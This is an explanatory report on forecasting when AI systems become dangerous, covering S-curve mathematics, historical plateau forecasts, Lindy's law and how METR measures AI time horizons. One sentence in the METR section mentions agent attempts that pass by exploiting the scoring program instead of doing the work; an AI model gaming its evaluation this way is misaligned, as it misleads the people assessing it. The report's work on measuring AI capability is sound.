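# Forecasting when AI systems become dangerous: judging where language models stand on the S-curve

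## What is being forecast, and what is an S-curve?

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text to write prose, answer questions, produce code and, increasingly, operate other software. Many people now use these models daily, although the models still make clumsy mistakes with things like calendars and bills. Forecasters are trying to predict when later models will be able to do serious harm, such as breaking into well-defended computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and so far they disagree about the date.

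Forecasting when AI systems become dangerous requires a measure of capability, a projected path along that measure, and a danger threshold. The threshold is the level of capability at which a system could cause serious harm, or help people cause it, under existing defences. A graph of rising exam scores provides a measure and a path, but it can't give a date because nobody knows what score would indicate that a model could shut down a power grid.

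*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 blog essay from Astral Codex Ten, gives the simplest version of the argument about the path. Someone draws a capability curve heading for a level labelled "High". A sceptic replies that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, redraws the curve so that it levels off early, and concludes that it will never reach that level. The essay concedes that no process grows forever, but the sceptic's conclusion follows only if the curve levels off below "High".

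### Exponential growth, logarithmic scales and the logistic curve

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. The time it takes to double is called its doubling time. If a capability score starts at 1 and doubles every six months, it reaches 4 after one year, 16 after two years, and 1,024 after five. On an ordinary graph, this growth looks flat for a long while and then shoots upward. On a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor (1, 10, 100, 1,000), it is a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. Forecasters like logarithmic scales because people can judge by eye whether a line is straight more reliably than whether a curve is exponential.

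An S-curve, or sigmoid, rises slowly, then fast, then levels off towards a ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, trace the shape to a growth process that feeds on itself and weakens beyond a certain point. In an epidemic every new patient infects others, until few people remain to infect. The standard example of an S-curve is the logistic curve:

y(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

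Here y is the quantity at time t, L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, e is the constant 2.718, and t₀ is the inflection point, the moment when growth per unit of time stops rising and starts to fall. The same curve follows from a rule about growth:

growth per unit of time = k × y × (1 − y/L)

While y is tiny compared with L, the bracket is close to 1 and the rule reduces to k × y, which is exponential growth with a doubling time of about 0.69/k. As y approaches L, the bracket shrinks towards zero, and so does the growth rate. Growth is fastest when y is half of L, so a logistic curve has its inflection point at half its ceiling. Other S-curves can have the inflection point elsewhere, such as the asymmetric Gompertz curve, where it is at about 37% of the ceiling.

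Now give the score in the example a ceiling of 100 and leave its early growth rate unchanged.

| Years | Exponential growth | Logistic curve, ceiling 100 | Logistic gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 16 | 13.9 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 64 | 39.3 | 25.4 |
| 4 | 256 | 72.1 | 32.8 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 91.2 | 19.1 |

After a year the two columns differ by about 3%, which ordinary measurement error would hide. This is why an inflection point is hard to locate in advance. How much a ceiling matters depends on the danger threshold. If the threshold is 50, exponential growth crosses it after 2.8 years and the logistic curve after 3.3, so the ceiling delays the crossing by six months. If the threshold is 150, exponential growth crosses it after 3.6 years, but the logistic curve never reaches it.

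Claims about "acceleration" need to specify a scale, because the same stretch of a curve can accelerate on an ordinary scale and slow on a logarithmic one. On an ordinary scale, the logistic curve accelerates for more than three years, up to its inflection point. On a logarithmic scale, which shows proportional growth, it slows from the start. By the inflection point its proportional growth rate has halved, so a score that used to double in six months is now growing at a rate that would take a year to double it.

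A curve can also level off because of a limit in the measure rather than in the thing measured. Exam marks stop at 100%, however well the candidate could do on a harder paper. If a system's pass rate follows a logistic curve towards 100%, its odds of passing (passes divided by failures) keep growing exponentially even as the pass rate levels off.

### Four paths

The simplest path AI capability could follow is steady exponential growth. Past and future capability would then lie on the same straight line on a logarithmic scale, and a forecaster would need only the doubling time to predict when capability will reach a given threshold.

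Growth could also be faster than exponential, with doubling times that shrink and a line that curves upward even on a logarithmic scale. The usual reason to expect this is that a technology may help improve itself. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, gives computer chips as a precedent, since engineers design each generation of chips with computers that run on the previous one. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would fit into five years. No real process can do that, so growth must eventually depart from this pattern, though it may pass a danger threshold first.

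On a third view, language models are on one S-curve and are getting close to its ceiling. Carlini, a machine-learning security researcher, lists several possible causes of a ceiling: training data or computing power could run out, the method could have a hard limit, or investors could lose patience. The American space programme is a precedent for the last of these. NASA's share of the federal budget grew about fortyfold in the seven years after its founding in 1958, then fell by half within another five. Anyone who extrapolated from the early 1960s would have expected bases on the Moon, which were physically possible but weren't built because funding was cut.

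The remaining candidate is a chain of S-curves, in which a new method takes over as the old one levels off. Each method flattens, but overall performance can keep climbing, sometimes at a nearly exponential rate. Carlini's example is the move from vacuum tubes to transistors. Nobody could have packed a million tubes into a square inch, but transistors made that unnecessary. This path is awkward to forecast because it looks exactly like a single S-curve until the new method arrives.

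In March 2025, Carlini thought language models might outdo human experts at most economically useful mental work within three to five years, or might improve only in "normal" ways. Carlini expected something in between.

### Aircraft speed as a chain of S-curves

Aviation has the best-documented chain. Loftin's *Quest for Performance* (1985), a history published by NASA, describes the aeroplane's development as a series of technological levels, with engineers refining each in small steps until a new concept took them to the next. The world speed record shows two of these levels. Propeller aircraft with piston engines raised it from 194 miles per hour in 1920 to 407 in 1931 and 469 just before the Second World War. They then reached a physical limit, because a propeller loses efficiency when the air around its blades approaches the speed of sound, and a bigger engine does not fix this. According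 to Loftin, the maximum speed of propeller aircraft in regular service has not risen since the war.

Jet engines, which need no propeller, arrived just as the speed curve for propeller planes flattened. In November 1945 a British Gloster Meteor set a record of 606 miles per hour. By 1965 the record was 2,070, and in 1976 an American SR-71 reached 2,193, which no crewed jet has officially beaten. This second curve then levelled off and the chain of S-curves ended, partly for lack of demand. According to Astral Codex Ten, the last generation of engines reached its limit and there was no economic or political will to develop a better one.

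Science News' *600 Miles per Hour Is Limit of Speed for Present Planes* (1932) has held up well as a claim about the piston-engined planes of its day. They never came near 600 mph in level flight, and their descendants still fall short of it. But other aircraft passed that speed within thirteen years. Claims that language models "cannot" do something are ambiguous in the same way, because they may be about the present method or the whole field.

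The propeller figures also show the difference between slowing and a plateau, which people often confuse in arguments about AI. Growth in the speed record slowed between 1931 and the war. The record rose about 15%, after more than doubling in the previous eleven years, but new planes were still clearly faster than old ones. The record reached a plateau after the war. A heavily modified fighter raised it to 483 mph for piston-engined planes in 1969, a gain of 3% in some thirty years. A capability that is improving more slowly can still cross a danger threshold, only later than a straight line would suggest, whereas one that has reached a plateau below the threshold will not cross it until another method comes along.

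### How language models learn and act

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training takes, and it is a rough measure of how much effort and money went in. Carlini puts the most expensive training run of 2019 at a few tens of thousands of dollars and the largest runs five years later at a few tens of millions.

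Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. The model attempts many problems, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its r1 model largely this way, by giving its earlier model, v3, many hard problems and reinforcing whatever had led to right answers.

The result was a reasoning model, which works through a problem over hundreds or thousands of tokens before it answers. Critics had argued that language models could never solve problems with many steps, because they do a fixed amount of computation for each token. Reasoning models get around this limit by producing more tokens.

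An agent is a language model that takes actions, such as reading a file or web page or running a command, and uses the results to decide what to do next. It can repeat this for minutes or hours, working through a harness, the software that connects the model to files and tools. An agent's performance can depend heavily on its harness. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) ran one of Meta's models on the same everyday tasks in five harnesses, and the model's pass rate ranged from 38% to 56%.

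A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets developers and outsiders compare systems. Benchmarks do not stay useful for long. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), a results page for difficult programming tasks, showed the best models at almost 88% in October 2026. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models and uses a newer version instead. Tracking progress over several years therefore requires a longer-lasting measure than a single test, such as the length of task that a system can finish or an index that combines many benchmarks.

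### What systems can and cannot do in December 2026

The best AI systems are now extremely strong on problems with clear right answers. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, mentions formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a programming language for computer-checked proofs. School exams no longer challenge them much. A reporter gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the 74 English reading and mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, and it got all of them right, by its own estimate in under five minutes (Korea Times, *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math*, 2026). Agents can also operate a computer for long stretches. OpenAI reported in September that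 GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task.

The same systems fail at things that people find easy. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 simple prompts, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When four related attempts all had to be right, their average fell to 85.8%. Much of that drop is expected, because a system that is right 97% of the time and makes independent errors gets four in a row right only 89% of the time. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers.

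Language models do worse on longer professional work. *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026), a Polish news report from Spider's Web, covers a benchmark from Google DeepMind and the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The benchmark's 200 tasks, such as checking a building's floor plans against its elevations, would each take an experienced specialist three to eight hours. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, met an average of 56.6% of the more difficult requirements, so it may have completed fewer than half of the tasks without errors.

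Results on everyday errands are similar. In November, Koc and colleagues tested twelve models on 100 tasks derived from real users' requests, in workspaces full of outdated files and conflicting records. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of its attempts. The grading was strict: in a task about choosing a restaurant, 522 of 531 attempts picked the right venue, but only 152 passed, mostly because the rest did not name the files behind the choice. Other failures would have annoyed any user. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that agents overlooked a school pick-up in 79.5% of attempts at one task and recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of attempts at another. Even GPT-6 Astra got the same task right three times out of three in fewer than half of cases.

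## Can a turning point be seen before it arrives?

Results this mixed could come from a method close to its ceiling or from one with most of its growth still ahead. Sandberg and colleagues explain why fitting an S-curve to several years of scores usually fails to show which. Data from before the inflection point determine the early growth rate well, but they contain very little information about the ceiling, and sometimes none.

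### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

Sandberg and colleagues start from a general rule for S-shaped growth:

y′ = k · H(y) · y

Here y′ is growth per unit of time, and k is again the early growth rate. H(y) is the damping term, a factor that falls from 1 to 0 as y rises from near zero to the ceiling L. In the logistic rule, H(y) = 1 − y/L, and other S-curves have other damping terms. The ceiling affects growth only through H, so it has almost no effect while y is small.

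A quantity that starts at 1 with a growth rate of 1 could grow towards a ceiling of 50 or 500, or without any ceiling.

| Time | Logistic, ceiling 50 | Logistic, ceiling 500 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 6.6 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 26.4 | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| 6 | 44.6 | 223.5 | 403.4 |
| 8 | 49.2 | 428.3 | 2,981.0 |

At time 2, a ceiling of 500 has lowered the value by just over 1%, and a ceiling of 50 has lowered it by 11%. A careful observer might notice the 11% difference, but only if they already knew that the growth rate was exactly 1. Usually they have to estimate the growth rate from the same data. An exponential with a growth rate of 0.94 and no ceiling matches the ceiling-50 curve at times 0 and 2 and stays within 3% of it in between. By time 6, that exponential has reached 281, while the curve with the ceiling is at 45.

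Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if unlimited observations would reveal its value. The ceiling of a logistic curve is identifiable, since three perfect measurements determine the whole curve. With noisy early measurements, though, the ceiling is only weakly identifiable, because a very wide range of ceilings fits the data about equally well.

Armstrong, one of the paper's four authors, had already calculated in the blog post *estimating logistic curves* how much data a forecaster would need to tell a logistic curve from the exponential that most closely matches it. Up to the inflection point, the two never differ by more than about 2% of the ceiling. Suppose that measurement errors are typically a tenth of the curve's value at the inflection point. If the data stop when the curve is halfway to that value, the forecaster needs at least 69 measurements. If they run up to the inflection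 point, 14 might be enough, and if they run on to three-quarters of the ceiling, five might be. These numbers are optimistic because they rely on independent errors, measurements at the most informative moments, and only one exponential to rule out.

### When even perfect data do not help

With some damping terms, better measurements of early growth do not help to estimate the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues give the example H(y) = min(1, 2 − 2y/L), where growth is exactly exponential until y reaches half the ceiling L, and damping then begins. Ceilings of 50 and 500 therefore produce identical numbers until y reaches 25, and even infinitely many error-free measurements below 25 could not distinguish them.

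This function is a caricature, but real limits can behave similarly. In *why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, the post that preceded the paper, Armstrong points out that early damping and the damping that finally stops growth may have different causes. If so, the early damping doesn't help predict the later damping. For example, the early buyers of a new technology may be enthusiasts who behave nothing like the majority, who determine how far the technology spreads. The supply of training data could limit language models in this way, since it need not slow developers down until it runs short.

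Sandberg and colleagues also simulated an epidemic in which the damping comes from the make-up of the population. The population is split into a small group, with a tenth of the people, and a large group with the rest. In one version, 30% of the small group and 80% of the large group are immune, and everyone who catches the disease becomes infectious after a day. In the other, only 10% of the small group and nobody in the large group are immune, but people in the large group take ten days to become infectious. The two versions produce the same case numbers for 18 days, so anyone forecasting on day 18 should make the same forecast for both. The curves then separate sharply, because one epidemic is running out of people to infect and the other has barely reached most of the population.

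Assuming that growth is logistic to get around this produces what Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty". A logistic curve has only three parameters, and software can always look for the best three, but the ceiling then comes largely from the assumption that damping increases linearly with y.

### Why the predicted turn is always close

Forecasts from fitted S-curves are biased as well as uncertain. In another simulated epidemic, Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly refitted a logistic curve as new cases came in. The estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast, and it stabilized only when the real inflection point arrived, at around time 20. A health official relying on these fits would have predicted for weeks that growth would soon slow.

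The estimated ceiling drifts in a similar way. A logistic curve has its inflection point at half its ceiling, so a fit that puts the inflection point at today's date puts the ceiling at about twice today's level. The final total can't be determined from early data, where the only guide to scale is the current level.

Modis (2007), who defends the method, also reports this bias. Drawing on 15,000 to 20,000 logistic fits made over 22 years, Modis warns in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that a fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows, and that noisy data make this worse. Modis recommends running several fits with different weights on the data points and keeping the one with the highest ceiling, within reason. Even with this correction, a forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates proved 18% too low ten years later. Sandberg and colleagues suggest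 treating a ceiling estimated before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping is strongest early on.

Waiting for the curve to bend, instead of relying on fits, can also mislead forecasters. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modelled the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain, including how a lockdown lowers the growth rate of infections. If the lockdown is strict enough, growth turns negative and active cases peak. If it isn't, cases return to exponential growth at a slower rate. The curve bends downwards either way, so forecasters can't tell from the bend alone whether a peak is coming.

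By 29 March the Spanish curve was visibly bending and the model fitted the data well, but the model's estimated chance of a peak under the existing measures was only 26%. The peak came around 18 April. The estimate could still have been sound, because on 30 March the government closed all businesses that did not provide key services, which Castro and colleagues think may have helped. When they repeated the exercise with error-free simulated data, a wide range of futures still fitted.

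### The record of early plateau calls

Oil provides the longest record of such forecasts. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. The year of peak production is the inflection point of the total amount extracted, so he was forecasting a turning point on an S-curve. American output peaked in 1970 and stayed below that level for more than four decades, until shale drilling expanded. World output kept rising. Sandberg and colleagues collected the many later predictions of an imminent world peak and found that they had failed fairly consistently, though not all of them came from S-curve fits. Oil should have been a favourable case for forecasting, because it is finite and the data are plentiful.

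Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, adds two more examples. In edition after edition of its annual World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency forecast that new solar installations would level off, but solar deployment kept growing at about the same rate. In countries where birth rates were dropping steadily, United Nations demographers kept projecting that the decline was about to slow, and it continued. Alexander notes that birth rates may finally have levelled off in South Korea last year, but not yet in Colombia or Chile. His worst example is an S-curve that a Wharton team fitted to AI data in early 2026.

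Alexander chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so they can't show how often predictions of a plateau fail. A fair count would include the successes. For example, anyone who said in 1976 that the aircraft speed record was about to level off was right. The failures do show that a forecaster can be right that a limit exists and still misjudge by decades when it will matter.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, growth in cases ended later than fitted S-curves predicted and sooner than exponentials implied. Sandberg and colleagues cite a paper from July 2020 that combined a logistic model with machine learning and predicted a peak in late October, with 14.12 million infections worldwide in total. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. Later waves and government failures explain part of the error, but predictions of this kind were consistently too low. Exponentials were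 no better over longer periods. Spanish cases were growing exponentially in early March 2020, but the number of active cases peaked within six weeks.

Epidemic forecasts are also hard to score because people react to them. An alarming forecast that leads a government to act will look too pessimistic afterwards, but Sandberg and colleagues count that as a success.

### When S-curve forecasts work

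Forecasts from S-curves are much more accurate when the data extend past the inflection point. The mathematician John D. Cook tested this in *Trying to fit a logistic curve* (2025) with a logistic curve that had a ceiling of 1 and an inflection point at time 0. He picked 16 random points on the curve, added a small measurement error (typically 0.05), and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. The software could not find an answer with points from before time −2, or with points up to the inflection point. Over repeated trials, points up to time 2 gave estimates between 0.83 and 1.70, and points up to time 3 gave estimates between 0.90 and 1.18. The curve reaches 88% of its ceiling by time 2, so even a forecaster who has seen most of the growth can be badly wrong about how much is left.

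Modis is more optimistic, putting the error on the ceiling at ±20%, with 95% confidence, if each data point is accurate to about 10% and the data cover about half of the fitted curve. This probably differs from Cook's result partly because the types of error differ. Cook's errors are the same size everywhere, so they are large relative to the small early values, whereas an error of 10% shrinks along with the value. But Modis's figure also assumes that growth is logistic, and it depends on how much of the *fitted* curve the data cover. That reliably indicates how much of the real curve they cover only if the fit is already right.

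Modis also sets two conditions: something should be multiplying and competing for a limited resource, and future events should be only of kinds already in the historical data. When marketers objected that a competitor might launch a powerful new product, Modis would ask how often that had happened during the period the data covered. The answer was always "many times", so the fitted curve already allowed for such launches. By the same logic, a new AI method would not upset a forecast if the data already included several such methods, but an unprecedented kind of change would.

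Independent knowledge of the ceiling also helps. An epidemic cannot infect more people than there are, and in the simplest models it stops growing at an even lower level:

L = P · (1 − 1/R₀)

P is the population and R₀ is the number of people each infected person infects at the start. The ceiling is half the population if R₀ is 2 and two-thirds if R₀ is 3. Armstrong suggests drawing a pure exponential up to the known ceiling, then estimating how far the real curve will lag behind it. But R₀ is most uncertain early in an epidemic, when the forecast would be most useful.

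Knowing the growth rate in advance should also help, although the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. Sandberg and colleagues ran 500 trials in which they estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points before its inflection point. The true ceiling was 1. Their estimates averaged 0.88 when they treated the growth rate as unknown and 1.04 when they treated it as known. But they had assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. The midpoint of that range is 1, so guessing the midpoint would have been correct even without the data.

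AI capability has no counterpart to population size. Alexander's list of things forecasters do not understand includes what intelligence is and why larger models keep getting better.

### Lindy's law as a default

Alexander suggests that a forecaster who cannot model the process at all use Lindy's law, the rule that something that has lasted a certain time will, on average, last about as long again. He illustrates this with a geyser that has a sign giving the time of its last eruption. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, another in the next hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have had to arrive at the very end of an enormous cycle. If it was ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely.

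The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott reasoned in the same way when he visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, as the physicist Carlton Caves recounts in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). The Wall was then eight years old. Gott saw nothing special about the timing of his visit, so he gave a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life, meaning that the Wall would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years later.

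Alexander dates the current trend in AI from 2019, which made it seven years old in May 2026. If it ends within two more years, it will have lasted less than nine years in total, and more than 7/9 of its life is already over. If the present is a random moment in the trend's life, the chance of being that close to the end is 2/9, or 22%. More generally, the chance that something now aged t₀ survives to at least age t is

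S(t) = (t₀/t)^α

with the exponent α equal to 1. This is a Pareto distribution, and for a seven-year-old trend its median is seven more years. "Ending" in this argument means changing shape. A sudden acceleration would count, so the chance of a slowdown within two years is lower than 22%.

Alexander uses a Pareto distribution while admitting that he doesn't know what it means for AI. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) offers a mechanism. Suppose a trend has the same risk of ending every year, but nobody knows how large that risk is, and every value from zero up to some maximum is equally likely. Each year the trend survives is evidence against the higher values. Averaged over the possible values, the chance of survival falls roughly as 1/t, which is a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. The forecaster's estimate of the risk falls over time, even though the risk itself stays the same. A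 version in whole years, which goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that a trend that has lasted n years will end in the next one. After seven years, the chance of a break within two more is 20%, close to Alexander's figure.

The exponent matters more than this agreement suggests. Alexander states the law in terms of an average, but Ord shows that the exponent is 1 only if the *median* remaining life equals the present age. If the *mean* does, the exponent is 2, and the chance of surviving two more years falls from 7/9 to (7/9)², so the chance of an end within that time rises from 22% to 40%. The exponent is also 2 if the yearly risk grows in proportion to the trend's age and its overall size is again unknown. If the risk grows exponentially, as it does for people in old age, the Lindy effect disappears. AI could be such a case if its costs keep multiplying while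 the budget for it is finite.

**When did the trend start?** Alexander concedes that 2019 is a somewhat arbitrary starting point. Another of Alexander's Astral Codex Ten essays, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, lists landmarks on the way to today's language models, any of which could serve as the start. The table gives the chance that the trend ends within two years of May 2026.

| Starting point | Age in years | Exponent 1 | Exponent 2 |
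|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 | 11% | 21% |
| 2017, the transformer (the design behind language models) | 9 | 18% | 33% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 | 22% | 40% |
| 2022, chatbots | 4 | 33% | 56% |
| 2024, reasoning at length before answering | 2 | 50% | 75% |

A range of 11% to 75% is too wide to support many conclusions. Still, even the lowest figure rules out certainty that progress will continue, and most of the others aren't high enough to predict confidently that it is about to stop.

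For solar power, the rule would have beaten the experts. After ten years of steady growth, it gives a 9% chance of a change within the next year, while the official forecasts in effect assumed a change every time. Ord credits Gott with considerable success in using it to predict the runs of Broadway plays and the reigns of world leaders. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, objects that such tests prove very little, because about half the members of any large group chosen without regard to age will be in the first half of their lives. This doesn't mean that a particular member whose age is known has an even chance of reaching twice that age.

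In 1999 Caves tested Gott's rule using a list of 24 pet dogs belonging to members of a university physics department. Six were more than ten years old, and under the rule each had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000 per dog, at two to one in Gott's favour, that they would not. Gott declined. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

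Gott's rule fails for dogs because their normal lifespan is common knowledge. Caves shows that the rule is valid as a prediction only when no such time scale is known. The problem is less obvious in baseball. In 1996 the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, and the rule gave them a 10% chance of winning it by 2005. The chance was 26% if every club was equally likely to win each year, and the White Sox did win in 2005.

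A forecaster's default estimate also depends on whether they reason from how long growth has lasted or from the level it has reached. Suppose that a quantity has doubled every year for seven years, rising from 1 to 128. Lindy's law gives a median of seven more years of doubling, which would take it to 16,384. Applying the same reasoning to the level suggests a ceiling of about twice the present value, or 256. The estimate based on time is better founded, because a ceiling of 256 would mean that the quantity is now halfway up its S-curve. As Sandberg and colleagues note, a quantity following an S-curve spends most of its time near the bottom or the top, so halfway up is one of the least likely places for it to be.

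Alexander offers the law as a fallback for answering sceptics who say that AI will never reach some alarming level but give no model of why it should stop. He does not recommend ignoring what is known about the inputs. Forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost to build, and according to Alexander, those who study the matter closely think that developers can keep scaling up at the current rate for another few years. Gott's rule is a poor guide when this kind of time scale is known. In such cases, Caves advises forecasters to use whatever time scales are available, even if they are hard to turn into exact probabilities, and above all to keep watching the process, since current information is usually more informative than the process's age.

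## How can AI capability be measured over several years?

Caves's advice to keep watching the process only helps if there is a dependable way to measure it. No single test of language models has stayed informative for long, and even while a test is informative, its scores misrepresent how fast models are improving.

### Why a single benchmark misleads

Suppose the best model's ability rises by one unit every six months, and a benchmark's pass rate is a logistic function of ability that reaches 50% at ability 0.

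| Year | Ability | Pass rate | Gain over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | |
| 0.5 | −2 | 12% | 7 points |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 1.5 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 2 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 2.5 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
| 3 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |

Ability rises at a constant speed for all three years, but the scores seem to accelerate until the middle of the second year and then flatten. Someone who saw only the scores might infer a breakthrough in year two and a dead end in year three.

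When a model scores 95%, the benchmark is close to saturation. One more unit of ability would add about 3 points, or three questions on a 100-question test, and a few faulty questions could hide that gain. Scores near zero are just as uninformative.

Benchmark writers add to the problem when they select questions for difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) points out that the questions in two well-known tests, HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, were chosen to be hard for the best models of the time. Models therefore start with low scores by design, whatever else they can do. Models from different periods are also hard to compare, because a test that challenges a recent reasoning model is far too hard for GPT-2, a 2019 model.

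There are two main ways around this. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, ties its scale to the time people need for the same work, a measure that comes from outside the tests. The research organisation Epoch AI links many benchmarks into one index, so that new tests can replace old ones as they saturate.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model would complete successfully half the time. Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in March 2025 with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person about one second. A multiple-choice question about which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and working out how to convert data from one format to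 another takes 56 minutes. Making a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster takes eight hours.

METR first measures how long tasks take people. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years' experience on average. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so two successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. Failed attempts do not count, although only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded on tasks of a minute or more.

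AI agents then try the same tasks, usually six to eight times each, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR's staff also look for attempts that passed by exploiting the scoring program instead of doing the work. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

probability of success = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates for each model. This logistic curve describes how one model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. It contains no dates and assumes nothing about the path of progress. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. Setting the probability to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

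80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The slope β determines how far apart the two horizons are. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which corresponds to a β of 0.6. If its β had been 1, the 80% horizon would have been three hours.

People often misread time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its estimates, explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always passed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours,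 always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, not as one long task.

The task lengths also depend on who is timed. The people METR hires start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee or a freelancer would. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the whole scale rests on a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what a 12-hour horizon means in a particular workplace. It matters less for the trend, because timing a group that was three times as fast at everything would divide every horizon by three and leave the doubling time unchanged.

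### Running out of hard tasks

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its task suite, which added 73 tasks and removed 15, for a total of 228. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. But only five of those 31 have human timings, one fewer than in the previous version, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, reports that 29% of tasks in the whole suite lack usable timings and rely on an expert's estimate of their length instead. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that these figures are off by up to a factor of four in 80% of cases, compared with up to a factor of three for a single timed attempt. The longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than labeled, since the most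 extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated.

The new tasks raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, which made growth since 2023 look faster. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two versions of the test measure slightly different things.

METR calculates a confidence interval for each model by resampling. It randomly draws task families (groups of similar tasks) from its suite, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within those families and attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve. It does this many times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The interval therefore reflects luck in which tasks were in the suite, but not errors in the task lengths.

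The journalist Timothy B. Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from roughly 5 to 66 hours. It is lopsided because the model failed few of the long tasks. Some random draws leave out most of those failures, so the fitted curve hardly falls within the suite's range of task lengths and crosses 50% somewhere beyond it. No task in METR's suite is longer than 30 hours, so the upper limit is more than twice the length of any task tested.

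METR's choices in analysing the data matter too, especially for a model so close to the limit of the suite.

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as passed | about 9 h |
| Correcting for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leaving out tasks that METR has published | 7 h 11 min |
| Leaving out published tasks and correcting for errors | 5 h 20 min |

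In the second row, doing better on short tasks surprisingly gives the model a shorter 50% horizon, because the curve is assumed to be logistic. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit those failures only by sloping gently everywhere, which makes it reach 50% later. Without those failures, the best-fitting curve is steeper. It crosses 50% at nine hours instead of twelve, and the 80% horizon nearly doubles, to over two hours.

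A model could have seen the published tasks in training. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised the research tasks responsible for most of the difference. METR attributes the difference to Opus 4.6 being unusually good at optimisation problems like these. Either way, five research tasks had a large effect on the result. The correction for errors in task lengths is also very uncertain, and METR can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60% for the best models.

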